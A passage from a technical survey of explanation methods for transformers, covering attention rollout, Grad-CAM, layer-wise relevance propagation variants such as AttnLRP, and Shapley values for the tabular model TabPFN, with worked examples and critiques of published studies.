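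Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a trained network does not choose its attention weights freely for each text. They trained whole models to match the original predictions with different, adversarial attention weights. They then gave both sets of weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. The weights from normal training helped this classifier more, so they did carry information about the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found datasets on which equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, which makes those datasets useless for testing whether attention explains anything.

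Both papers mainly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so neither resolves the question for transformers with many layers and heads. Later tests on transformers support the sceptics. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compares rollout on BERT with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is masked. The correlation was 0.08 on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and 0.04 on the longer reviews in IMDB.

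In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) removed tokens from the input to LLaMa 2-7b, an open language model, while it predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. They removed the lowest-ranked tokens first in one run and the highest-ranked first in another, then measured the area between the two output curves, which is large and positive for a good ranking. A random ranking scored −0.07 and rollout scored −3.49, so the tokens that rollout ranked highest mattered less than those it ranked lowest.

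### Class activation maps on image patches

Class activation maps are the popular visual explanation for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer outputs a grid of cells, each summarising the region of the picture around its position. Grad-CAM, the most common version, uses gradients to identify which features in the grid favour a class, then enlarges the resulting map and lays it over the picture.

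Overlaying an attention map on an image assumes that a cell's position indicates what the cell represents. This assumption is weaker in a vision transformer because every attention layer lets a patch take in information from any other patch. By the last layer, the vector that started as the top-left patch may describe a wheel at the bottom right. Residual connections preserve some of the patch's own content, so position is still somewhat informative, but it doesn't guarantee where the evidence came from.

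The classifier uses only the vector of a special classification token, so the gradient with respect to every patch's final vector is zero and an ordinary Grad-CAM map would be blank. Chefer and colleagues instead applied Grad-CAM to the classification token's row in the last attention layer. The resulting maps differed between classes but located the evidence less well than raw attention weights.

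Grad-CAM does better when the evidence is in one place. Achtibat and colleagues applied an adapted version to the language model Mixtral 8x7b as it answered questions about a passage. The token it ranked highest was part of the correct answer 82% of the time. On film reviews, where sentiment is spread over the whole text, the same method scored −0.82 for LLaMa 2-7b, well below the score of a random ranking.

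### The basic rule of relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) follows the whole computation, not just the attention maps. As it passes the output score back, it divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what each input contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j,\qquad z_j=\sum_i x_i w_{ij}+b_j$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $w_{ij}$ its weight, $b_j$ a constant and $\varepsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron adds contributions of 6 and −2 to get 4. If it receives a relevance of 2 from the layer above, its inputs receive 3 and −1. A function that acts on one number at a time, such as one that sets negatives to zero, passes its relevance on unchanged.

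The relevance in each layer should sum to the same total, a requirement called conservation, which lets the scores be read as shares of the output. The constant $b_j$ complicates this because it takes a share that no input receives. The usual convention counts it as an extra input.

A rule can conserve relevance and still give a wrong explanation, for example by always assigning all the relevance to the first input. In a purely linear network, the proportional rule is justified because an input's relevance equals the drop in output when that input is set to zero. But transformers contain three operations for which the proportional rule has no obvious form: products of two computed quantities, the softmax function and normalisation.

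Early applications avoided the problem. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) uses LRP to find which attention heads matter, so it stops at the layer containing the heads instead of continuing to the words.

### Chefer and colleagues: relevance-weighted rollout

Products break conservation because each factor receives the full result as its relevance. In 2 × 3 = 6, treating the 3 as a weight gives the 2 a relevance of 6, and treating the 2 as a weight gives the 3 another 6, so the total doubles. Residual connections only add, which preserves the total, but they can produce scores large enough to obscure all the others. If one branch outputs 1,000 and the other −999, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999.

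Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance of the two branches or factors so that their total matches what came in and neither share exceeds it. They do not carry the relevance down to the pixels. Instead, they put it into a better version of rollout:

$$\hat A^{(l)}=I+\text{mean over heads of }\bigl(\nabla A^{(l)}\odot R^{(l)}\bigr)^{+}$$

"Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization" (Chefer et al., 2021) introduces a method that, in each layer, multiplies every attention weight's relevance $R$ by the gradient $\nabla A$ of the class score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. It then combines the layers as in attention rollout. Both the gradient and the relevance depend on the chosen class, so "dog" and "cat" get different maps.

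One test of the method masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and averaged the accuracy of ViT-base, a vision transformer. Accuracy should fall sharply when the most relevant pixels are masked first and stay high when the least relevant are masked first. Another test used 4,276 images with hand-drawn object outlines and counted how many pixels each map classified correctly as object or background.

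| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Pixels matching the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 | 79.7% |
| LRP stopped at the last attention layer | 19.6 | 50.5 | 76.3% |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 73.5% |
| Raw attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 67.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 | 64.4% |
| Older LRP rule, down to the pixels | 41.9 | 43.5 | 51.1% |

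In the last row, an LRP rule designed for networks whose activations are never negative did worse on a transformer than displaying the attention weights, which justifies the repair effort. The new method led in all three columns, although its lead over rollout in the middle column was small.

The outline test is weaker evidence than the masking tests because it measures plausibility. If a car classifier relies on the highway, a faithful map would lose points for highlighting it. Chefer and colleagues' test on BERT has the same weakness, because it compared the top-ranked words of film reviews with passages that people had marked as justifying the rating.

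The method also cannot show evidence against a class, because it discards negative products. Achtibat and colleagues add that multiplying gradient by relevance yields something close to an average squared relevance, which is not a share of the output.

### Ali and colleagues: holding two quantities constant

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) returns to scores that sum to the output. It starts from a simple gradient method that multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. This method gives the same scores as the basic LRP rule in a network of linear layers and ReLU units without bias terms, but it fails at the normalisation layers of a transformer.

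A small function is enough to demonstrate the failure. Take $f=x_1/\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$, which divides a number by the length of the vector it belongs to. At $(3,4)$ the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}=\frac{x_2^2}{5^3}=0.128,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}=-\frac{x_1x_2}{5^3}=-0.096$$

Multiplying the gradients by the inputs gives attributions of +0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero instead of 0.6. Gradient-times-input attributions sum to the rate at which the output grows when all inputs grow in proportion. That rate is zero here because doubling both inputs leaves the output unchanged.

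Ali and colleagues prove that the same happens in real normalisation layers. The total relevance shrinks to $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\text{Var}[x])$ of its original value, where $\text{Var}[x]$ is the variance of the numbers being normalised and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant in the layer. With a variance of 1 and a typical $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the total is left. In one of their models, which recognised handwritten digits, the sum of the attributions was almost anticorrelated with the output.

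Treating the denominator as a constant while computing the explanation fixes this problem. With the denominator held at 5, the function becomes $x_1/5$, and its attributions of 0.6 and 0 again sum to the output.

Holding the denominator fixed restores conservation, but this choice ignores how $x_2$ lowers the output. If $x_2$ were zero, the output would rise from 0.6 to 1. Shapley values with a reference point of zero also sum to 0.6, but they give 0.8 to $x_1$ and −0.2 to $x_2$, if the output is taken to be zero when both inputs are zero.

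Ali and colleagues likewise hold the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ constant, so the attention output becomes an ordinary weighted sum of the value vectors, to which the proportional rule applies. If two tokens have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 2 and 4, the output is 2.5 and the tokens receive relevance scores of 1.5 and 1.0. The queries and keys, which determined the weights, receive no relevance. Programmers can implement both repairs by blocking gradients through the two fixed quantities.

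Ali and colleagues compared the methods on nine datasets of text, images and molecules. For text, they ran insertion tests that started from placeholders, and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way, so higher is better. Three of the text results and one for molecules are:

| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 sentences | Hate-speech tweets | BACE molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 | 0.624 |
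| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.659 | 0.653 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.646 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.645 |
| Normalisation constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.702 |
| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.707 |

Most of the improvement comes from the normalisation repair. Fixing only the attention weights changes little and slightly lowers two of the four scores. Gradient times input ranks the words of IMDB reviews almost as well as the full method, even though its totals are badly wrong. As with SHAP, a method can rank inputs well and still assign them inaccurate amounts.

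Some questions require signed amounts of relevance rather than a ranking. Ali and colleagues looked for gender bias in a public DistilBERT sentiment classifier by collecting the signed relevance of every name in a set of film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But "lee", "barry" and "coen" raised the rating most, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" were among the names that lowered it most.

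Two analyses labeled "LRP" may have used different rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not in the feed-forward blocks.

### AttnLRP: rules for the softmax function and for products

Holding the attention weights constant means that the explanation never covers why the model attended to one word and not another. Achtibat and colleagues wanted to include this, so AttnLRP has a rule for each step that Ali and colleagues skipped:

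1. At a product of two computed quantities, each factor receives half the relevance. In the example of two tokens, the values receive 0.75 and 0.50 instead of 1.5 and 1.0, and the attention weights receive the other 0.75 and 0.50.
2. At the softmax function, the relevance $R_{\alpha_i}$ of the attention weights becomes relevance of the scores $z_i$ from which softmax computed them: $R_{z_i}=z_i\bigl(R_{\alpha_i}-\alpha_i\sum_k R_{\alpha_k}\bigr)$.
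3. Each score is itself a product of a query and a key, so they again receive half each.
4. Normalisation layers pass relevance through as in Ali and colleagues' method.

If the two scores in the example are 1.10 and 0, the softmax rule gives the first one 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 1.25), or −0.21, and the second one zero. The negative sign makes sense because a higher score for the first token would shift the average towards its value of 2, which is below the current output of 2.5.

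The attention weights had a total relevance of 1.25, but the scores received −0.21. A constant term absorbs the difference. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by arguing that softmax outputs equal shares, not zeros, when all its scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs. They also tried two earlier rules that assign all the relevance to the inputs. On a passage about Mount Everest, these rules produced relevance values of around $10^{15}$, compared with values between −4 and 4 under AttnLRP, and the resulting maps resembled noise.

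The main comparison covered four models. The first three columns show the area between the two removal curves. The last two columns show how often the top-scoring token was part of the correct answer in SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
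| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | not run | not run | not run | not run |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP has the best or joint best score in every column, but its gain over Ali and colleagues' rules on images comes mostly from a variant of the basic rule rather than from its new attention rules. Achtibat and colleagues used this variant in many layers of vision transformers. It suppresses noise by giving extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output. Adding it to Ali and colleagues' rules raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, and the new attention rules added only another 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues also tuned the variant's setting with removal tests of the same kind, and they warn that other models may need different values.

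For language models, the attention rules make a larger difference. The question-answering columns again measure plausibility, since a model may need more of the passage than the answer, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge. A different measure is the overlap between all positively scored tokens and the answer. On Mixtral, AttnLRP reached 0.72 on this measure, behind the 0.83 of AtMan, which weakens the attention to one token at a time.

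KernelSHAP's cells are empty because of how much computation it needs. It required 2,000 runs of the vision model per image, while AttnLRP needs about as much computation as one backward pass through the network.

Relevance propagation also scores the neurons inside the network, so researchers can intervene on the relevant ones. Phi-1.5, a small language model, completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". AttnLRP identified a relevant neuron in layer 17, and texts about cold temperatures activated it most. Achtibat and colleagues switched it off and strongly amplified another that AttnLRP had found relevant to "sweets". The model then continued the sentence with the "sugary treats of the candy store". This is better evidence of faithfulness than a plausible heatmap because the experiment changes the model itself. But amplifying a neuron can push almost any sentence off topic, so the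 experiment would be more convincing if it had only switched the first neuron off.

### Positional attribution

A transformer's input consists of words and their positions, and the earlier methods do not give position a score of its own. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, add one. When a model adds a position vector $P_i$ to a word's embedding $E_i$, they divide the relevance of the sum by the basic rule:

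$$R(P_i)=\frac{P_i}{P_i+E_i+\varepsilon}\,R(P_i+E_i)$$

If the position contributes 0.5 and the word 1.5 to one number in the sum, a relevance of 4 for that number splits into 1 for the position and 3 for the word.

LLaMA and many other current models use rotary encoding instead of adding a position vector. In every layer, it rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. For these models, Bakish and colleagues assign the rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. They then add up a token's positive scores from its embedding and from its position in every layer. They use AttnLRP's rules for everything else.

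With LLaMa 2-7b on IMDB, restoring tokens in order of relevance gave an average score of 0.796, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. The squared difference from the original output fell from 7.63 to 6.52. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMa 3-8B, the average score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 and the squared difference fell from 66.4 to 61.3. For next-word prediction, the average score barely changed, from 0.559 to 0.562.

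Bakish and colleagues report that their method beats AttnLRP on every measure for the three models trained on IMDB, and cuts the squared error by 51% for Tiny-LLaMa, the smallest, but their table does not fully support this. The 51% comes from a variant that scores only positions, while the full method cuts the error from 8.07 to 4.92, or 39%. When the least relevant tokens are removed first, the full method's error on Tiny-LLaMa is slightly higher than AttnLRP's (4.08 against 4.03). Results were also mixed on DeiT, a family of vision transformers. The new method's maps matched object outlines better at all three model sizes, but AttnLRP did better in half of the tests that masked the most relevant pixels first.

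The gain also depends on how the scores are added up. Without separate positive totals for each layer, the result on LLaMa 2-7b fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. Keeping only positive scores means the final scores no longer sum to the output, even though each propagation rule conserves relevance.

### When the tests disagree

Propagating relevance through the softmax function improves AttnLRP's results on the removal tests, but not its agreement with leave-one-out scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* reports both kinds of test on BERT. The "removal gap" is the difference between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first, so higher is better.

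| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Removal gap, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, Ali and colleagues' simpler rules agree much better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger removal gap. The paper traces the disagreement mainly to the middle and later layers, where holding the attention weights constant brings the scores closer to leave-one-out. AttnLRP's rule for products can help in earlier layers.

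Leave-one-out is a questionable benchmark, however. On IMDB, its removal gap is less than half that of either LRP method, probably because long reviews are repetitive. If a reviewer writes "dull", "boring" and "tedious", masking one word barely changes the prediction, so each gets a low score, but masking all three changes it a lot. A low correlation with leave-one-out may therefore mean that a method has given high scores to redundant words that matter as a group.

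A more serious objection is that the relevance scores for the same function can depend on how a programmer writes the calculation. The paper's example is $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which equals 24. If the program computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, propagation first splits the relevance of 24 equally between the bracket and $x_3$, then splits the bracket's 12 equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. Splitting the relevance among all three factors at once would give 8 each.

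An experiment tested whether this matters in a trained network, using a small attention model without softmax, whose multiplications can be done in two orders. The model recognised handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, but the correlation would be 1 if the scores depended only on the function the model computes. Standard attention has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping, so the experiment does not measure the size of the problem in ordinary transformers.

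The softmax rule has a related weakness. In the example with scores of 1.10 and 0, adding 1 to both doesn't change the attention weights or the output, but it changes the relevance the rule assigns from −0.21 and 0 to −0.39 and 0.19. Analysts should therefore treat relevance scores as describing one implementation of a model, and report the software and rules that produced them.

### Mixtures of experts, long inputs and other architectures

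Many recent language models replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with several, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, runs only the best few and averages their outputs with softmax weights. Mixtral 8x7b has eight experts per layer. Ali and colleagues' paper does not cover routers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended its approach by holding the router's weights constant, then replaced the constants with AttnLRP's rules one part at a time. The share of questions for which the top token lay in the answer rose as follows:

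| Parts of Mixtral that use AttnLRP's rules | Top token in the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Attention | 0.70 |
| Attention and the products inside each expert | 0.78 |
| Attention, products and router | 0.96 |

The router alone accounts for 0.18 of the improvement, so an LRP implementation written for ordinary transformers would explain this model much less well. Even the full version explains only how the router weighted the experts it selected. Unselected experts are not part of the calculation, so they cannot receive any relevance.

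On long inputs, relevance propagation takes much less computation than deleting one token at a time. For a passage of 4,060 tokens, the longest in the SQuAD tests, deletion takes 4,060 runs of the model, while LRP takes two forward passes and one backward pass if the software saves memory by recomputing intermediate results. These passages are short by current standards, and good results on them do not guarantee good results on inputs many times longer, where thousands of small scores may add up to more than the few large ones. Achtibat and colleagues also ran Mixtral with its weights rounded to 4 bits, but they leave open how the rounding affects the scores.

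Models without attention need new relevance propagation rules. State-space models such as Mamba process a text in order and carry a running summary forward, so their computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. *MambaLRP* (2024) follows the same procedure as the repairs for transformers. It finds the layers where relevance is not conserved, then reworks the rule for those layers.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid the slow work of writing new rules by hand for every architecture. Deep-learning software already records each prediction as a graph of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, to compute gradients. The paper's method, DynamicLRP, moves backwards through this graph and passes relevance on from each operation once all of that operation's relevance has arrived. A new architecture built from operations that already have rules would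 need no new ones. But the graph depends on how a programmer wrote the model, so two ways of coding the same multiplication could still receive different explanations unless DynamicLRP's rules correct for that.

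## TabPFN: Shapley values for a transformer that reads its training data

Banks, hospitals and schools keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each measurement. For years, the most accurate models for tables were boosted trees, ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Analysts could explain these models quickly with TreeSHAP. A transformer called TabPFN (Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Network) is now more accurate on many tables, but TreeSHAP doesn't work on it. Analysts can still compute Shapley values for TabPFN, but they must choose between two ways of removing a column, and the two can give different scores for the same prediction.

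### Prediction without further training

Most models adjust their weights to one training table and then predict from the weights alone. TabPFN instead gets its weights from more than 100 million artificial tables, according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). During pretraining, it learns to predict hidden labels in each table from the remaining rows. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains that the tables come from randomly constructed structural causal models, which are networks of invented variables that influence one another.

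An analyst gives TabPFN the whole training table with its labels, plus the new rows. The model predicts the missing labels in one pass, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it also lets a language model pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by the company that develops the model, describes three stages:

1. The model processes each column separately, so that the embedding of a value reflects how it compares with the rest of its column.
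2. It condenses each row into a single vector.
3. The training rows attend to one another, and each new row attends to the training rows.

Versions 2 and 2.5 instead treated each cell as a token, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). The redesign helped raise the limit from 1,000 rows in the first version to a million.

When TabPFN-3 predicts a class, its last step is a weighted average of the training labels:

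$$p=\sum_n \alpha_n\,y_n$$

Here $y_n$ is the label of training row $n$ and $\alpha_n$ is its attention weight, averaged over several heads. If three training patients have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first two had the disease, the predicted probability is 0.9. The weights show which patients counted most in this step, but not which columns were responsible. A doctor who wants to know whether the prediction came from a patient's age or blood pressure still needs an attribution.

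### TabPFN against boosted trees

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a variant of the company's September 2026 release ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables. On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tables, the standard version beat CatBoost, the strongest conventional model there, on 91% of the train-test splits. Competing pretrained models such as TabFM and EXAONE-Tabular also do well. Every method in TabArena's top ten is either a pretrained tabular model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models.

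In Prior Labs' own results on BeyondArena, a harder benchmark, tuned ensembles of fully connected networks still do best on very large tables, on predictions for later dates, and on predictions for groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches them on the last two kinds of prediction.

*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), a study from outside the company, compares the previous version, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost and LightGBM on eight medical datasets and finds mixed results. TabPFN-3 had a higher average score than XGBoost on small tables such as Diabetes (0.842 against 0.828), but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. XGBoost was clearly ahead on two large collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.819 against 0.792) and eICU (0.792 against 0.759). Analysts should therefore compare the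 models on their own table before deciding which to explain.

### Filling in a column or deleting it

A TabPFN prediction depends on the new row $x$ and on the training table $D$, so we can write it as $f(x;D)$. A Shapley value requires an output for every subset $S$ of the columns, and there are two common ways to get one:

$$v_{\text{fill}}(S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\,z^{(k)}_{\bar S};\,D\bigr),\qquad v_{\text{del}}(S)=f(x_S;\,D_S)$$

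KernelSHAP uses the first method. It leaves the training table unchanged, keeps the new row's values in the columns of $S$, fills the other columns with values $z$ from $K$ background rows, and averages the outputs. The second method deletes the other columns from both the new row and the training table, which reduces the table to $D_S$, and runs TabPFN again.

Deletion is impractical for most models because an analyst would have to retrain them for every subset. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* that TabPFN avoids this problem because it learns in context, so "retraining" it only means supplying a different table. The open-source library shapiq implements their method as TabPFNExplainer.

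The library's guide, *Explaining TabPFN*, calls deletion faithful to the model. This is true in one respect, because TabPFN can process a table with any set of columns and so makes every prediction in its normal way. Filling in can create impossible rows, such as a patient with another patient's weight but their own body mass index. However, a bank or hospital uses $f(x;D)$, with the full table. Without a column, TabPFN can extract more from the columns that correlate with it, so deletion compares the outputs of many different functions.

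Deletion is closely related to the observational Shapley values that Chen, Janizek and colleagues compared with interventional ones. Suppose TabPFN always predicts the true average outcome $y$ for people with the given values. Then

$$E[f(x;D)\mid x_S]=E\bigl[E[y\mid x]\mid x_S\bigr]=E[y\mid x_S]=v_{\text{del}}(S)$$

The left-hand side is the observational version's output for $S$, so the two methods agree. In practice they agree only approximately, because real predictions contain errors that differ from one reduced table to the next. Filling in values from randomly chosen background rows gives the interventional version.

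*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* also considers a shortcut that keeps the whole training table and marks the left-out values in the new row as missing. TabPFN accepts missing values, but the fact that a value is missing can affect the prediction. For example, doctors order some blood tests only when they suspect a serious illness, so a model can learn that a missing result is a sign of good health.

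### Two identical columns

Suppose a table contains the same measurement twice, as columns A and B. For one person, the model predicts 0.9, while its average prediction is 0.5. The model happens to use only A when given the full table.

| Columns present | Output when filling in | Output when deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

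The methods differ in the third row. When A contains other people's values, the model still uses A, so its average output falls to 0.5. When A is also removed from the training table, the model gets the same information from B and predicts 0.9.

With filling in, A adds 0.4 whether it comes first or second and B adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.4 and 0. With deletion, whichever column comes first adds 0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.2.

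Filling in shows which entries the model's prediction depends on, given the table it has. If a clerk mistypes A, the prediction can change, but a mistake in B has no effect. Deletion shows how much each column contributes to what TabPFN can predict from the available data. It gives A and B equal scores because they contain the same information.

The 0.2 is each column's half of the 0.4 lost when both A and B are dropped. Dropping only one causes no loss, so a method that drops one column at a time, which Rundel and colleagues also adapted, would give both columns a score of zero. An analyst who wants to shorten a questionnaire should test whole sets of columns.

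The two methods would agree if the model averaged A and B. Filling in either column would then lower the output to 0.7, and each column would again get 0.2. TabPFN may be closer to this case than to the one in the table, because it averages several predictions, each made with the data arranged differently.

### The computation involved

As with other models, a wide table has too many subsets of columns to run them all. Each subset also takes more computation than with a small model, because TabPFN's predictions depend on the whole training table. According to Prior Labs, once the table has more than about 128,000 training rows, the time for one pass grows with the square of the number of rows.

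Storing intermediate results saves much of this work. If the left-out features are filled in, the training table never changes, so TabPFN can process it once and reuse the result for every altered copy of every row. If they are deleted, TabPFN must process a new training table for each subset of features, but it can reuse each result for everyone whose prediction needs explaining. Prior Labs reports that storing these results makes computing Shapley values with shapiq up to 120 times faster for TabPFN-3.

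### Studies that explain TabPFN

Several applied studies compute Shapley values for TabPFN itself rather than for a proxy. In *Predicting student academic performance using TabPFN and SHAP*, Yin (2026) compared eight models on 800 test students and explained TabPFN's predictions with TabPFNExplainer, using deletion. The data cover 4,000 Spanish secondary-school students and have six columns, including weekly study hours, attendance and parents' education. Study hours had the highest average Shapley value, about 11.5 exam points, followed by tutoring at 5.3 and attendance at 3.8.

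The choice of method probably made little difference, since the six columns are almost uncorrelated. But at least one number in one of the printed explanations must be wrong. For a student with a predicted score of 76.94, Yin lists a baseline of 71.05 and six contributions that sum to 9.05, which makes 80.10. The baseline is a likely candidate, because Yin describes it as the average prediction, while deletion starts from the output with no columns, and shapiq lets the user set that value separately.

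TabPFN was only slightly more accurate than ridge regression, a linear model. It explained 92.16% of the variation in exam scores, compared with 91.79% for ridge regression, and its typical error was 4.85 exam points instead of 4.96. The difference was statistically significant on this dataset but not on a second dataset of student scores. A school might reasonably prefer the linear model and skip the explainer.

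Shawosh, Nisar and Alwahaishi's *Evaluating TabPFN* (2026) reports a gain that looks similar but matters more. On 13,904 health-insurance records, TabPFN explained 97.76% of the variation in claims and a random forest explained 96.85%. TabPFN therefore left 29% less variation unexplained, compared with 4% less for Yin's students. A transformer trained from scratch on the insurance data came last, at 93.31%, so TabPFN's lead probably comes more from its pretraining than from being a transformer.

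*Clinical prediction of intravenous immunoglobulin-resistant Kawasaki disease based on interpretable Transformer model* (Chen and Yang, 2025) used KernelSHAP, which fills in values for the columns it leaves out. Kawasaki disease inflames children's blood vessels, and some children don't respond to the standard treatment, intravenous immunoglobulin. The data had 15 columns and covered 1,578 children, of whom 170 were resistant to treatment. TabPFN predicted resistance with 97% accuracy on the validation set, compared with 87% for CatBoost and 77% to 79% for four other tree ensembles. Damage to the coronary arteries had the highest Shapley values, followed by a liver enzyme and a marker of inflammation.

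These accuracy figures are hard to trust. Because resistant children were rare, Chen and Yang created artificial ones by interpolating between similar real cases, and they describe this step before the split into training and validation data. If they worked in that order, the validation set would contain blends of children from the training set. The published numbers suggest that this happened. The random forest had an accuracy of 0.78, found 84% of the resistant cases, and was right in 74% of the cases it flagged. If $r$ of every 100 validation cases were resistant, it missed $0.16r$ and raised $0.84r\times 0.26/0.74\approx 0.30r$ false alarms. An accuracy of 0.78 means 22 errors per 100 cases, so $r$ is about 48, compared with 11 in the original data.

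TabPFN may benefit from such blends more than the tree models do, since it compares each new case directly with the training rows. KernelSHAP can still describe the resulting model correctly, but Chen and Yang go further and propose basing a clinical score on thresholds from the Shapley plots, such as 100 units per litre for the liver enzyme. Researchers would first need to test those thresholds on real children whose data the model has not processed. Chen and Yang also consider KernelSHAP too computationally demanding for clinics.

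*Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 54 routine blood measurements can be used to detect a form of asthma whose main symptom is a cough. The researchers developed TabPFN and XGBoost models on data from 533 patients, then recruited two more groups, one at the same hospital and one at another. They measured each model's AUC, the probability that it gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it.

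| Test group | Patients | TabPFN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients, same hospital | 105 | 0.964 | 0.890 |
| Later patients, same hospital | 59 | 0.925 | 0.846 |
| Patients at another hospital | 78 | 0.858 | 0.912 |

Yang and colleagues use Shapley values to explain TabPFN itself, the model they recommend, rather than a proxy. But XGBoost had the higher AUC at the other hospital, and they do not explain XGBoost's predictions. With only 78 patients, the confidence intervals overlap, so it's unclear which model would do better at a new hospital. At a cut-off of 0.5, TabPFN had higher accuracy at the other hospital, but Yang and colleagues had recalibrated only TabPFN's probabilities and acknowledge that this makes the comparison uneven.

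Sodium had the highest average Shapley value, followed by the international normalised ratio, a measure of blood clotting. This ratio is a rescaled version of the prothrombin time, which is also among the 54 columns, so the two are near-duplicates like A and B. Yang and colleagues used a model-agnostic SHAP explainer, which normally fills in columns, so the ratio's high rank could reflect which of the two columns TabPFN happened to use. Checking with TabPFNExplainer, or scoring the pair jointly, would show whether clotting matters more than the separate scores suggest.

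### Building the explanation into training

Developers can also train a model so that its Shapley values need little computation. The TabPFN-like model in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) outputs a baseline and a contribution for each column, which add up to the prediction. During training, the software replaces the values in random sets of columns with values from other rows, and penalises the model when the contributions of the remaining columns do not match its average output. The model learns to output, with each prediction, approximate Shapley values based on these replacements.

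SHAPformer, a transformer for forecasting, withholds inputs instead of replacing them. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues designed it to predict electricity demand and prices for each hour of the coming week (*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, 2026). They divide the inputs into groups, one for each of the past seven days of demand or price and one for each additional variable, such as temperature or the day of the week. During training, a mask stops the model from attending to some of the groups, so it learns to forecast from any subset. To explain a forecast, the software runs the model on every subset of groups and applies the Shapley formula.

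Hertel and colleagues compared SHAPformer with an ordinary transformer explained by three filling-in methods. KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP treat every hourly value as a separate input, and PermutationSHAP samples ten orders in which to add them. WindowSHAP uses the same groups as SHAPformer.

| Seconds per explanation | Demand | Price | Artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 137 | 190 | 252 |
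| PermutationSHAP | 484 | 789 | 1,124 |
| WindowSHAP | 3.5 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
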